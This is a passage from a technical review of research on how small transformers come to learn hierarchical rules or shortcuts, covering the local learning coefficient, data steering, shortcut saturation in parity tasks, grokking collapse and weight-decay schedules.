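| List of patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | **−172** |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best total. It needs 38 rules where the linear grammar needs 63, because it can describe a phrase once and reuse it anywhere. With 12 patterns there is little to reuse, and the crude any-order grammar has the best total.

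Transformers trained on the set with 120 patterns chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly 100% of the time, while those trained on the set with 12 did so about half the time, which is chance. Changing the number of layers did not make transformers trained on the smaller set prefer the hierarchical rule.

Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a correlation, and it rests on only two datasets. The advantage also depends on how well the grammars are written. After an automatic search found more compact versions, the hierarchical grammar's lead over the linear one on 120 patterns fell from 229 to 67. Qin and colleagues add that the comparison doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule appears late or why results differ between seeds.

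A Bayesian account can include the effect of training time. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns. A network could memorise the urns and identify which one the balls came from, or it could estimate the mix of balls afresh each time. Networks moved from memorising to estimating as the number of urns grew. With an intermediate number, they estimated at first and memorised later. A formula with three fitted parameters, which weighs each strategy's error against its complexity, predicted these changes closely. More training gives the error more weight, so a complex strategy that fits slightly better can eventually replace a simpler one.

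### The local learning coefficient

A grammar's length measures the simplicity of a description that people wrote, which may differ from what is simple for a network. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced, is a measure based on the network's own weights. Its definition takes three steps:

1. Start from trained weights at a low point of the loss L, the average error on the data.
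2. Find the volume V(ε) of all nearby weights whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε.
3. Reduce ε and see how quickly the volume shrinks. In the simplest case V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC.

This λ is not weight decay, although the two literatures use the same letter. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses λ for weight decay even though it draws on the theory behind the LLC.

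Lau and colleagues give two examples, each with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so the LLC is 1 and halving ε halves the area. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is 1/4, and halving ε reduces the area by only about 16%. In the second example, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. A low LLC therefore means that many changes to the weights barely increase the loss.

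A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples. Near a solution, weights whose extra loss is below about 1/n keep most of their probability. They fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ), so the whole neighbourhood has a probability of roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

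F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. If two solutions have the same loss, nL cancels and, apart from smaller terms, only the LLC (λ) determines which is more probable. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in the LLC makes the solution with the lower LLC about 450 times as probable as the other. If the losses differ even slightly, the difference in nL outweighs the difference in λ log n once n is large enough.

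Equal-Count and Nested can both fit the parentheses data perfectly, so this ranking should apply to them. The LLC also depends on the data, because L is an average over the training strings. Adding strings that both rules classify correctly leaves both losses at their minimum, but it can change how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In theory, the data can therefore change how two rules rank even if both rules classify every training string the same way.

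### Does training follow the Bayesian ranking?

The ranking describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights at once, while gradient training follows a single path. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis, not a theorem, that training finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that the weights found in practice aren't necessarily the most probable ones, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) says the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning.

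Stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler when the steps and batches are small and the gradient noise varies slowly across the weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that over long runs it favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, adjusted for how easily training can reach them. These results may not fully apply to transformers, which researchers usually train with Adam and for a limited time.

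In the parentheses experiments, Wang and Murfet's networks with identical settings followed Equal-Count about twice as often as Nested. If the ranking alone produced that split, the two LLCs would have to differ by only about 0.06, ignoring the smaller terms. It seems more likely that the initial weights and data order also influence which solution a network reaches.

### Steering networks with strings on which the rules agree

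Wang and Murfet used the LLC to design new training data for parentheses. They started with 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and 1,024 training strings. For each string, they estimated how the LLC of each network would change if the string became slightly more common, a quantity they call susceptibility. They then compared the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, scored by Nested, with the three lowest, and looked for strings that affected the two groups differently. Two types stood out:

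| Type | Example | Running balance |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost nested:** a well-nested string followed by `))` | `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 |
| **Almost equal:** counts that differ by two, with at least as much of the path below zero as above it | `))(())` | −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, −2 |

Equal-Count and Nested both reject almost-nested and almost-equal strings, so adding these strings to the training data gives no information about how to classify the out-of-distribution strings. Wang and Murfet expected almost-nested strings to raise the local learning coefficient (LLC) of Nested and almost-equal strings to raise that of Equal-Count.

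The changes to the data were large. For one dataset, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 negative strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the other, they removed 67,100 negative strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal ones. They then trained 100 networks on each new dataset. Like their 100 networks trained on the original data, these had three layers and four heads, and were trained with a weight decay of 0.001.

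| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy, scored by Nested |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost-equal strings, more networks learned Nested than before, though many still did not. When results form two groups, few networks may be near the mean, so the means here mostly reflect how many networks follow each rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same on an addition task, where the average over seeds improved gradually with network size while the most common result jumped.

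As intended, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC of networks that followed Nested and hardly affected those that followed Equal-Count. The almost-equal strings were meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but they lowered the LLC of all the networks, especially those that followed Nested. This still favoured Nested, though not by the mechanism Wang and Murfet had planned. They suggest that their method, which predicts the effect of tiny changes to the data, may be unreliable for changes this large.

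A simpler explanation, which doesn't use the LLC, starts from the two example strings. They contain the same symbols in a different order, so they are equally hard for a network that only counts. The almost-equal string is much easier for a network that checks for negative balances, because its balance is negative at five positions and the other string's at only two. More almost-equal strings would therefore make that check more useful early in training, and more almost-nested strings would make it less useful. A network that never develops the check learns Equal-Count.

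The two explanations may be compatible, since a string that a check handles easily may also constrain the check's weights less. To separate them, researchers would need strings for which the LLC and early training error predict different outcomes. The experiment also lacked a control dataset, changed by the same amount but in a way that should favour neither rule.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) have since tested susceptibilities on another task, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. Their measurements suggested that the network would learn this property more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained it on data with a larger share of sparse grids, it did learn faster, and with a larger share of dense grids it learned more slowly.

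### What holding depth and decay fixed leaves open

These experiments are strong evidence that data can change the rule a network learns, even without OOD examples in the training data. The parentheses experiment is especially convincing because the architecture, the weight decay and the correct label of every string stayed the same.

But holding a factor constant can't show that it is unimportant. Wang and Murfet retrained only three-layer networks at one strength of weight decay, and Qin and colleagues used one depth for each task. Li and colleagues' original sweep varied depth while the data came from the same process throughout. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while two-layer networks leaned strongly towards it, so the data alone don't determine the rule. It is unknown whether almost-equal strings would lead a one-layer network to learn Nested, or whether stronger weight decay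 would cancel their effect in a three-layer one.

The theory behind the LLC also allows depth to matter. The LLC measures a volume in a particular network's weight space, so adding a layer could change which of two rules is simpler even if the data stay the same.

The effect of data may also be much smaller in natural text than in artificial sentences. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with the same architecture on Wikipedia text with or without sentences that support hierarchical agreement. They then continued training on English text without such sentences. When the earlier text was also English, the supporting sentences raised accuracy on a test of English agreement from 56% to 61%, where chance is 50%. When it was German, Russian or Japanese, the gain was less than two percentage points. Even when both stages used English,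 the benefit disappeared if the same words had different token numbers in each stage, so what the models had learned about agreement depended heavily on the particular words.

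## How shortcuts fade, and when they come back

A network may follow one rule when its accuracy first levels off and another at the end of training. In the parentheses study, many networks seemed to drop First-Symbol during training, and Nested often appeared late. To study such changes, researchers need a task with a known shortcut and a way to measure how much a network relies on it.

### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

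In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on rows of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule is the parity of the sum, meaning whether the total is odd or even. The shortcut is the parity of the largest number. The shortcut gives the right answer for 4, 8, 15, 2, 6, because the sum (35) and the largest number (15) are both odd. It fails for 3, 8, 14, 2, 6, where the sum is 33 but the largest number is 14. A row where the shortcut fails is called a counterexample.

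Accuracy on counterexamples shows what a network is doing:

| What the network does | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the parity of the largest number | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the parity of the sum | 100% | 100% |

As with the OOD parentheses strings, accuracy near zero is a sign that the network is consistently using another procedure, here the shortcut, rather than guessing. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because a network could get it by guessing or by using the rule on half of the rows and the shortcut on the other half.

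Accuracy can also hide gradual change. Suppose the shortcut adds s to the score of the answer it favours, and the rule adds g to the score of its own answer. On a counterexample these answers differ, so the network is wrong as long as g is smaller than s. Accuracy stays at 0% while g grows from zero to just below s, then jumps once g exceeds s. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model of grokking with this property. The network's test accuracy improves well after it learns the useful feature, because leftover influences still determine its answers. In that model the delay can persist without weight decay.

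As a second measure, Chou and Hoang recorded how much of the final position's attention goes to the largest number. The input contains five numbers, a start marker and an end marker, so even attention would put one seventh, or about 14%, on the largest number.

### More shortcut, more generalisation

Chou and Hoang varied r, the share of the 16,384 training rows on which the shortcut gives the right answer. At r = 0.5, the shortcut is no better than guessing. At r = 0.9, about 1,600 rows are counterexamples.

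The networks had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads per layer, and each setting used 30 seeds. Each run made 15,000 passes through the data (60,000 steps) at a learning rate of 0.001. The cumulative decay ηλT was therefore 6 at λ = 0.1 and 24 at λ = 0.4, compared with at most 1 in the parentheses study.

Chou and Hoang tested each network every 100 passes on 2,048 counterexamples. They say that a network generalises if it gets all of them right in at least one test. The table gives the share of seeds that did so:

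| Network | r = 0.5, λ = 0.1 | r = 0.7, λ = 0.1 | r = 0.9, λ = 0.1 | r = 0.5, λ = 0.4 | r = 0.7, λ = 0.4 | r = 0.9, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% | 7% | 23% | 50% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% | 3% | 57% | 70% |

Making the shortcut more reliable helped two-layer networks learn the rule, but it hindered one-layer, one-head networks with λ = 0.1. The two-layer result is surprising because a standard remedy for shortcuts is to balance the data, which here means moving r towards 0.5. Chou and Hoang also found this result when they made the parity of the first number the shortcut, with two-layer, two-head networks at λ = 0.1 generalising in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs as r rose.

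At r = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the two-layer runs that generalised began with a phase in which accuracy was nearly perfect where the shortcut was right and close to zero on counterexamples. After anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on counterexamples began to rise towards 100%, suddenly in some runs and gradually in others, while accuracy on the other rows stayed nearly perfect. Almost all the one-layer networks stayed in the first phase until training ended.

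Attention to the largest number changed as well. One-layer, one-head networks trained at r = 0.9 ended with 99% of their attention on it. Two-layer, two-head networks ended with 22% there if they had generalised and 62% if they had not. For two-layer, one-head networks, the figures were 15% and 54%, so the successful ones gave the largest number about the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Chou and Hoang measured attention on the same single example row for every network, so other rows might give different figures.

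### What the 9:1 ratio means

Chou and Hoang explain the second phase by shortcut saturation. Once the network confidently gets the shortcut-consistent rows right, the error on those rows is close to zero and they barely change the weights, while the counterexamples still produce large gradients. At r = 0.9, Chou and Hoang expect a counterexample's gradient to be at least r/(1 − r) = 9 times as large as a consistent row's. They suggest that these large gradients reorganise the attention heads if the network has enough capacity.

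The ratio can be derived by assuming that a network relies entirely on the shortcut and gives the shortcut's answer a probability p on every row. With the usual training loss, each row pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer, which is 1 − p for a consistent row and p for a counterexample. Consistent rows make up a share r of the data, so they strengthen the shortcut with a total push of r(1 − p), while counterexamples weaken it with a total push of (1 − r)p. The two are equal when p = r.

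At r = 0.9, the network therefore settles at 90% confidence in the shortcut. Each counterexample then pushes against the shortcut with a strength of 0.9, and each consistent row pushes towards it with a strength of 0.1, which is the 9:1 ratio. But there are nine times as many consistent rows, so the pushes cancel out and the confidence stays at 90%.

The measured ratios fit this calculation well for one-layer networks:

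| r | Expected ratio r/(1 − r) | 1 layer, 1 head | 2 layers, 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 16.8 |

In the one-layer networks at r = 0.9, the gradients from the two groups of rows also point in almost exactly opposite directions, as they should when training has stalled. We would therefore expect a ratio of 9:1 from a network stuck on the shortcut. The higher ratio in two-layer networks could just as easily be a result of learning the rule as a cause of it.

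A network can still stop relying on the shortcut, because both groups of rows push it towards the true rule. These pushes add up to r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r), or 0.18 at r = 0.9. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse this competition mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their network has two layers of neurons and no attention. Its input is a long list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two entries are equal. The shortcut is a third entry, which agrees with the label on most of the training data.

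LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training finds the shortcut first and that its strength grows exponentially. If counterexamples are rare enough, the network still relies on the shortcut after an amount of training that would have been enough to learn the rule on its own. When counterexamples make up a fixed share of the data, a simplified version of the theory lets the rule overtake the shortcut. While the shortcut dominates, the rule grows at the rate

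2r(1 − r) · ln(r/(1 − r)).

This is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. Cutting the counterexamples from 10% to 1% therefore makes the rule grow about four times more slowly, and cutting them to 0.1% almost thirty times more slowly. With no counterexamples, this mechanism never replaces the shortcut.

In simulations with enough counterexamples, some neurons learned the rule while others kept the shortcut, so the network never fully lost the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same order of learning on pictures of coloured digits, where a network relies first on colour and only later on the digit's shape.

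### Why were balanced data so bad?

Saturation doesn't fully explain Chou and Hoang's main result. None of the two-layer, two-head networks generalised on balanced data (r = 0.5) with λ = 0.1, although balanced data should help most, judging by the combined push towards the rule. That push, 2r(1 − r), is 0.5 for balanced data and 0.18 at r = 0.9, but these totals are only a rough guide to how fast the weights change because AdamW rescales gradients.

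A simpler explanation is that the shortcut teaches the network part of the rule. With balanced data, knowing four of the five numbers doesn't help predict the parity of the sum, because half of the numbers from 0 to 19 are odd and so the fifth is equally likely to be odd or even. The network has to combine all five correctly before its general accuracy improves at all. At r = 0.9, it gains accuracy as soon as it can tell whether the largest number is odd, and it can reuse that ability on the other four.

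Chou and Hoang's measurements support this. They scored how well the information a head passes on separates odd from even numbers, with a maximum possible score of 0.867. At the point in training when their heads most strongly favoured large numbers, two-layer, two-head networks averaged 0.80 at r = 0.9 but only 0.29 at r = 0.5. One-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9 averaged 0.74 and still failed, so separating odd from even numbers is not enough.

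This would also explain why LaBonte and Muthukumar found that a shortcut slows the learning of the rule. Their shortcut uses a separate entry that the rule doesn't use, so learning it doesn't help the network learn the rule. Researchers could test the explanation by adding an extra symbol to each row of five numbers that matches the correct answer 90% of the time. This shortcut should help two-layer networks as much as the largest number did if saturation is what matters, but much less if the network needs to learn parity first.

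Balanced data are not always harmful. When the task used numbers from 0 to 10 and λ was 0.1, all ten two-layer, two-head networks generalised at every value of r, including 0.5. This version of the task is easier, partly because it has only about 161,000 possible rows instead of 3.2 million.

Chou and Hoang also tried ternary tasks, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by three. In these tasks, a shortcut unrelated to the answer is right on a third of the rows. With the first number's remainder as the shortcut and λ = 0.1, two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 93% of runs at r = 0.15, in none at r = 0.33 and in 90% at r = 0.5. The shortcut helped even when it was right less often than chance. This is consistent with both explanations, because the first number gives information about the answer whenever r differs from a third.

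When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, depth had the opposite effect. One-layer, one-head networks did best, generalising in 50% of runs at r = 0.5, while no two-layer setting exceeded 27%. At λ = 0.4, the one-layer networks reached 37% and no two-layer setting exceeded 3%. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal and call the effect of depth the least portable of their findings. The effect of r, by contrast, appeared in all four of their main tasks.

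They also say that their evidence about the mechanism is correlational. They observed that attention shifts away from the largest number in networks that generalise, but they did not test whether shifting it makes a network generalise. They did disable attention in one-layer networks that relied on the shortcut, which raised accuracy on counterexamples by about 42 percentage points, from near zero to close to chance. Attention was therefore part of the shortcut, but disabling it did not make the networks follow the rule.

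### Networks that lose the rule again

Chou and Hoang count a network as generalising if it gets every counterexample right once, even if it later fails. At r = 0.9 and λ = 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks generalised in this sense, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance. The 70% in the table is therefore the share of networks that found the rule at some point. Only six networks (20%) kept it.

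They conclude that stronger weight decay lets networks find the rule but prevents them from keeping it. This is plausible, but they count the regressions only at λ = 0.4, and some networks regressed at λ = 0.1 too. Without a count for λ = 0.1, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to weight decay. When two-layer networks first generalised, 97–100% of their heads met Chou and Hoang's test for taking part in the rule, but only about two thirds did at the end of training.

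A network can also lose a general rule when there is no obvious shortcut to return to. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for 20,000 passes, with five seeds at each weight decay strength (λ). At the end, all five networks still generalised at λ = 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. Verma reads this as more frequent collapse at higher decay, but with so few runs the differences could easily be chance.

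Too little decay can also cost a network its rule, as *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* found for the feed-forward network described earlier.

Once a network gets every row right and its gradients become small, strong decay could plausibly cause a regression by continuing to shrink the weights until errors reappear. Because AdamW rescales gradients, even a modest error can produce a large step after a long period of small gradients. If that step damages the rule, the network has to learn again, and the shortcut is faster to learn than the rule. None of these studies tested this sequence directly.

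### When the general solution comes first

In some tasks the general solution appears early and a more specialised one replaces it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example pairs a list of eight numbers, x, with a number y, which is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by a hidden coefficient, plus some noise. The coefficients stay the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to predict each y from its x and the examples before it.

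The training sequences use only M different sets of coefficients, so a network can solve the task in two ways. It can estimate the coefficients from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients. This works for any coefficients. It can also memorise the M sets and work out which one fits the examples. This is more accurate on the training data but fails on new coefficients.

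With M between 16 and 128, the networks first came close to ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the memorised sets. Their error on sequences with new coefficients fell and then rose. With M of 362 or more, the networks came close to ridge regression and stayed close to it.

Carroll and colleagues explain the change with the free energy described earlier, which weighs loss against the LLC. For intermediate M, they expect ridge regression to have a higher loss but a lower LLC. It is therefore preferable as long as

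n × (difference in loss) < log n × (difference in LLC).

For example, if the loss differed by 0.001 and the LLC by 5, the memorised solution would become preferable at about 55,000 examples. The change comes later when M is larger, because a longer list of known coefficients helps less, which makes the difference in loss smaller.

Carroll and colleagues' measurements partly fit this account. As M increased, the LLC of the memorised solution rose past that of ridge regression at about the point where ridge regression became temporary. Unexpectedly, the memorised solution's LLC stopped rising above M = 32. The theory also implies that every network should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with a large M never did, and the researchers leave open why.

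This change resembles the fading of a shortcut, because in both cases a network moves from a solution that is easier to learn to one that fits the training data better. The better fit is the intended rule in the task with five numbers, where the shortcut gets the counterexamples wrong, and memorisation in the regression task. Training lowers the training error in both tasks, whether or not that improves the network's answers on unfamiliar inputs.

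Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, show how the amount of data affects whether a network first learns a rule or starts copying its training images. They trained networks to generate black-and-white images of 36 pixels. The pixels form groups of G, and each group must satisfy a parity rule, so the last pixel in a group depends on all the others. They recorded when at least 90% of the generated images obeyed the rule, and when at least 10% were exact copies of training images.

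Most of the networks were diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image step by step. With 4,096 training images, these models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for G = 2, 10,000 for G = 3 and 100,000 for G = 4. They began copying training images much later, at around 460,000 steps according to a fitted formula, and group size hardly affected this. The number of steps before copying began grew almost in proportion to the number of training images. For G = 6, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images copied them before learning the rule, but models trained on 4,096 or more could learn the rule first.

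More data therefore gives a network more time to learn a difficult rule before it memorises. This may be why the order differs in modular addition, where the networks had only a few thousand pairs to memorise.

Copies of training images also obey the rule, so a high rate of valid images doesn't show that a network is still producing new ones. Wang and colleagues could detect the change to copying only by comparing the generated images with the training set.

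Stronger weight decay generally delayed copying in GPT-style transformers, which generate one pixel at a time, but had no strong effect on the timing in diffusion models. In the GPT-style models, the interval between learning the rule and copying was longest at λ = 0.3, and both slowed down at λ = 1 and above. The best value of λ is uncertain because repeated runs with the same settings differed about tenfold in when they learned the rule. Weight decay seems to have worked against memorisation in these models, as it does in grokking, but it delayed memorisation, whereas in grokking it removes it afterwards.

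### What late fading requires

A network drops a shortcut late in training only if something still favours another solution after it has learned the shortcut. Counterexamples in the training data can do this. First-Symbol is wrong on a quarter of the parentheses training strings, so ordinary training error pushes a network away from it. Equal-Count is right on every training string, which leaves no errors to correct, so a late move from Equal-Count to Nested must come from something else, such as weight decay, a difference in LLC or the randomness of training. The theory that Carroll and colleagues use covers changes to a simpler solution with the same loss only if it includes further, smaller terms.

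The network must also be able to learn the later solution, which can take far longer than learning the shortcut. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last symbol of sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar builds sentences from nested groups of two or three symbols, and the input doesn't mark where the groups begin and end.

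The networks went through four stages, each with a lower error on new sentences. At first they used only the two symbols before the last one. They then learned to recognise the group before the final one, which let them locate the start of the final group. In the later stages they reconstructed larger and larger parts of the sentence's structure. The theory predicts a loss of about 1.21 for the first stage and 0.69 for the second, and the networks' error levelled off near these values. Parley took checkpoints at 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 steps as typical of the four stages. Three-layer networks never reached the final stage on the full range of sentences, even after about ten million steps, while six-layer networks did.

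A researcher who stopped training at one of these plateaus would conclude that the network predicts from nearby symbols. On this task, they could at least see that the network had room to improve, because its loss would still be above the known minimum. They couldn't see this from ID accuracy on the parentheses task, which looks the same before and after structural grokking.

Training for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because networks can also lose the rule. Chou and Hoang trained 30 two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9 and λ = 0.4. Judged by the best score from each run, 70% of them succeeded, but only 20% kept the rule. Almost none would have succeeded if tested early in training, while they still relied on the shortcut. When the networks are tested can therefore matter as much as the settings a study compares.

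## Whether weight decay chooses the rule or only removes unused circuits

A network can lose a general rule when weight decay is too strong or absent, so decay affects which rule the network ends up with. There are two ways it could do this. It could determine the rule, meaning that the network would not build the circuit for it without decay. Or the network could build that circuit anyway, and decay would only remove leftovers, such as memorised answers or an early shortcut, that no longer help on the training data but still influence the answers to unfamiliar inputs.

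OOD accuracy alone can't separate the two claims, because it can change under both. Researchers learn more by changing the decay itself:

| Change | If decay chooses the rule | If decay only removes leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| No decay at all | The network doesn't build the circuit for the later rule | The circuit is there, but leftovers may override it |
| Decay only late in training | The network still has to learn the rule, and it may be too late | The rule appears as the leftovers shrink |
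| No decay once the network has the rule | The network may keep the rule or drift away from it | The network keeps the rule |
| One cut in the size of all weights | This helps if small weights are what matters | This does little, because the leftovers stay as large relative to the rest |

The most direct test would be to train a network without weight decay, disable the circuits suspected of being left over, and see whether the later rule appears. Doshi and colleagues came close to this with an experiment on modular addition with wrong labels. Their networks learned to add even without regularisation, so decay only had to remove the memorised wrong labels. Most of the other evidence is less direct.

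### Decay for a quarter of the run

Ali switched weight decay on and off during training on a version of the anchor-function task. Each of eight letters stands for a fixed, random rearrangement of the numbers 0 to 15. The input is a number and two letters, and the answer is the result of applying the two letters' rearrangements to the number in turn. The training set covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of letters, and the other 19 pairs are the OOD test.

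Two-layer networks trained for 20,000 steps. Some had decay of λ = 0.001 throughout, and others had λ = 0.004 for a quarter of the run, which gives the same total. The table shows accuracy on the unseen pairs, scored by the composition rule and averaged over three seeds:

| Steps with decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
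| All 20,000 | 91% |

Ali describes 15% accuracy as chance level, although guessing one of 16 numbers would give about 6%. Without weight decay, accuracy stayed between 13% and 17% at all six sizes of initial weights that Ali tried. On this task, networks composed rather than memorised only when trained with decay, and applying it for a quarter of the run was enough.

Ali concludes that a limited window of training decides whether a network composes or memorises. The result for weight decay applied only in the last quarter of training doesn't fit this well. It is reported as chance in the paper's list of contributions but as 73.5% in two places in the results section. If the results section is right, networks trained for 15,000 steps without decay could still change in the last 5,000, so whether they would compose or memorise was not yet decided.

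Four-layer networks show a similar pattern. They averaged 43% with weight decay in the last quarter of training, 46–54% with decay in the middle, and about 10% with early decay or none. Decay throughout training gave only 15%, although the same setting worked well with two layers.

Three seeds are few for results that vary this much. The same two-layer networks with constant decay averaged 91% in one experiment and 77% in another. Among nine four-layer runs with decay in the middle, four scored at least 65% and two scored below 20%.

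Ali tested how the size of the initial weights affects training, using 12 seeds and applying weight decay for a single window in every run. With large initial weights, all 12 networks reached at least 84%. With initial weights a little under half that size, only eight passed 50%, so decay alone didn't determine the outcome. The result also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that smaller initial weights help networks compose.

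### Why does decay in the first quarter fail?

Ali argues that decay in the first quarter does nothing because neither the memorised answers nor the general rule has formed yet. A finer sweep makes this hard to accept. Ali kept the window at 5,000 steps and moved its start:

- **Start at step 0:** 15% on unseen pairs
- **Start at step 100:** 61%
- **Start at step 400:** 93%

The first and last of these windows share 4,600 steps. If decay in the first 400 steps did nothing, the whole difference would have to come from the last 400 steps of the later window. It seems more likely that decay in the first few hundred steps does harm.

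Decay from the first step may fail because it is too strong. Inside the window λ is 0.004, and constant decay of 0.003 also failed, averaging 28% on unseen pairs. Such strong decay may keep the weights too small for the network to learn much. When the decay stops at step 5,000, the network is in effect starting a run without decay, so it memorises and ends at 15%. A network that first trains without decay for 400 steps, about 70 passes through the 720 training examples, may have learned enough to withstand the decay.

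If so, the first window fails because it applies strong decay to an untrained network, and the failure doesn't show that early decay has no effect. Accuracy on the training pairs would help to test this explanation, because it should stay low until the decay stops.

Ali also gives a mathematical model of how decay could choose a rule. One part stores a separate table for each pair of letters, and another uses weights shared by all pairs. The tables learn at a speed that doesn't depend on the initial weights. The shared part multiplies two small matrices, so at first it learns at a rate proportional to the square of the initial weight size. If decay is applied after the tables have learned but before the shared part has, it shrinks the tables. The training error then returns, and the shared part learns to correct it.

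This clearly describes weight decay choosing the rule rather than removing unused circuits, because the network learns the general rule only after decay has weakened the memorised answers. But the shared part of the model can't compute the rule. It applies the same transformation to the number whatever the letters are, then multiplies the result by a single coefficient for the pair. For a given number, it can therefore produce at most two answers, one for positive coefficients and one for negative, while composing eight different rearrangements requires many more. The model also predicts that decay late in training has no effect, which conflicts with the 74%.

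The experiment is good evidence that weight decay changes the outcome on this task. It doesn't show whether networks trained without decay already contain a working circuit for composition. The success of late decay is compatible with either possibility, so researchers would have to look inside the networks just before decay starts to find out.

### Other tasks, other schedules

Ali found no critical window on addition modulo 67. With constant weight decay, a two-layer network reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs after about 700 steps. When decay was on only from 10% to 60% of the way through the run, reaching 95% took 3,500 to 3,600 steps. Both networks ended near 100%.

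Some of this delay is the wait for decay to begin. If the run had 20,000 steps, as in the other experiments with windows, decay started at step 2,000. The comparison shows that decay can start late and still lead to grokking. It had no condition without decay, so it can't show whether decay was necessary for grokking.

The timing of weight decay made no difference to the main result on SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The training set contained "jump" only on its own, and the test used it in longer commands. No network got any complete test sequence right, whether decay was applied early, in the middle of training, throughout or not at all, so training never found a general rule for decay to favour.

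### Switching decay off after grokking

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* changed the decay after a network had already learned to output the running balance of balanced parentheses strings. Starting from a network trained with λ = 1, the experiment continued training at four strengths of decay:

| λ after grokking | Accuracy on new strings | Fit of a linear probe | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
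| 0 | 97.3% | 0.99 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.90 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.71 | 14.3 |

The probe predicts the running balance from the network's internal activity, and a fit of 1 is perfect. Without weight decay, the weight norm ended more than two and a half times as large as with λ = 1, yet accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. The network kept the rule without continued shrinkage or even small weights.

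Decay did change how the network stored the running balance, compressing the information without removing it. A linear probe read the balance less accurately as decay increased, but a small neural network used as a probe achieved a fit of about 0.99 in every condition. Stronger decay also made attention more even.

In the paper's experiments, the models needed weight decay to reach a generalising solution within the length of the runs, but not to keep it. Across the four kinds of task the paper counts, all 24 runs with decay generalised and none of the 24 without decay did. The paper's conclusion that decay drives compression and not generalisation is therefore true only after grokking.

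The removal claim predicts this, since nothing in the training data would rebuild the discarded circuits. The result is also consistent with weight decay selecting the rule, if that selection lasts once made. It is evidence against the idea that decay has to keep pushing a network towards a rule throughout training. The rule may not last indefinitely, though, because the feed-forward network in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* eventually stopped generalising without decay.

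The experiment concerns memorising and generalising. Every string in it is well nested, so it can't help explain the choice between Equal-Count and Nested.

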